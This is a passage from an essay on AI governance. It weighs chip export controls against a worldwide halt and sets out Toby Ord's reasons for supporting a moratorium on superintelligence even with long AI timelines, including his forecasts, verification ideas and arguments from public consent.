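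Another commenter guessed that China would have a 30% chance of being level with the best chipmakers in 2035 under free trade, 50% if America blocked only its most powerful chips, and 80% if it blocked them all. If these guesses are even roughly right, blocking chips could help America in a short race and hurt it in a long one. Forethought also expects China to have more influence over AI if timelines are longer, whatever the cause.

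The value of export controls depends on how quickly other countries could catch up. Much the same would be true of a halt in one country alone. A worldwide halt does not depend on timelines in this way, because it is not meant to keep one country ahead. If advanced AI arrives later, that can make a worldwide halt less necessary or easier to arrange, but it does not by itself give a rival country the lead.

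### A moratorium with long timelines

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, supports a moratorium on superintelligence even though he thinks AGI could easily be more than ten years away. In an interview in July 2026, he gave 2038 as his median for transformative AI, by which he meant AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubled the speed of scientific progress. He also doubted that self-improving AI would lead to an explosion in ability, partly because AI had not shown that it could invent new theories or choose the right questions.

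He preferred the word "moratorium" because a pause suggests that development will start again automatically, while a moratorium would require society to find a good reason to lift it. He thought anyone who imposes an enormous risk on strangers should first have to meet ordinary standards of evidence. He also thought building superintelligence would be very hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it. Even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War.

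Ord's long timelines made him more hopeful about a treaty, because gradual progress would let leaders see the danger in existing systems instead of having to imagine it. He expected verification to be difficult but thought people gave up on it too quickly. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union looked for a way to prove they were getting rid of nuclear bombers. Someone eventually suggested sawing the planes in half and leaving the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord thought the two sides in an AI treaty could destroy matching amounts of computing power in a similar way.

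He also argued that slow projects can be worth pursuing even though AI might arrive before they finish. A five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value because of that risk, he said, but it would still be better than a quick project if it could do ten times as much good. By this reasoning, a treaty campaign may be worthwhile even if it has only a 50% chance of finishing in time.

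Ord had not decided exactly what a moratorium should prohibit. He mentioned a cap on AI capabilities, a limit on how fast they may grow each year, and limits on using AI for AI research. He accepted that a ban could provoke a backlash, or leave many companies waiting just below the limit, ready to race when the ban ended. But he thought the ban might also come to be accepted as normal, as the rejection of human cloning has.

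Ord's position shows that a person can want a ban without expecting superintelligence soon, but short timelines are still part of his argument. His 80% range for transformative AI ran from about three years to more than a hundred. If he splits the remaining 20% equally between earlier and later dates, he gives about a 10% chance that it will come before mid-2029, and he said he could not rule out its arrival in nine months. He compared governments to a town near a volcano whose experts disagree about whether it will erupt in one year or ten. The town needs an evacuation plan for the first case and earthworks for the second. But his point about public consent would still apply if the experts all agreed on ten years.
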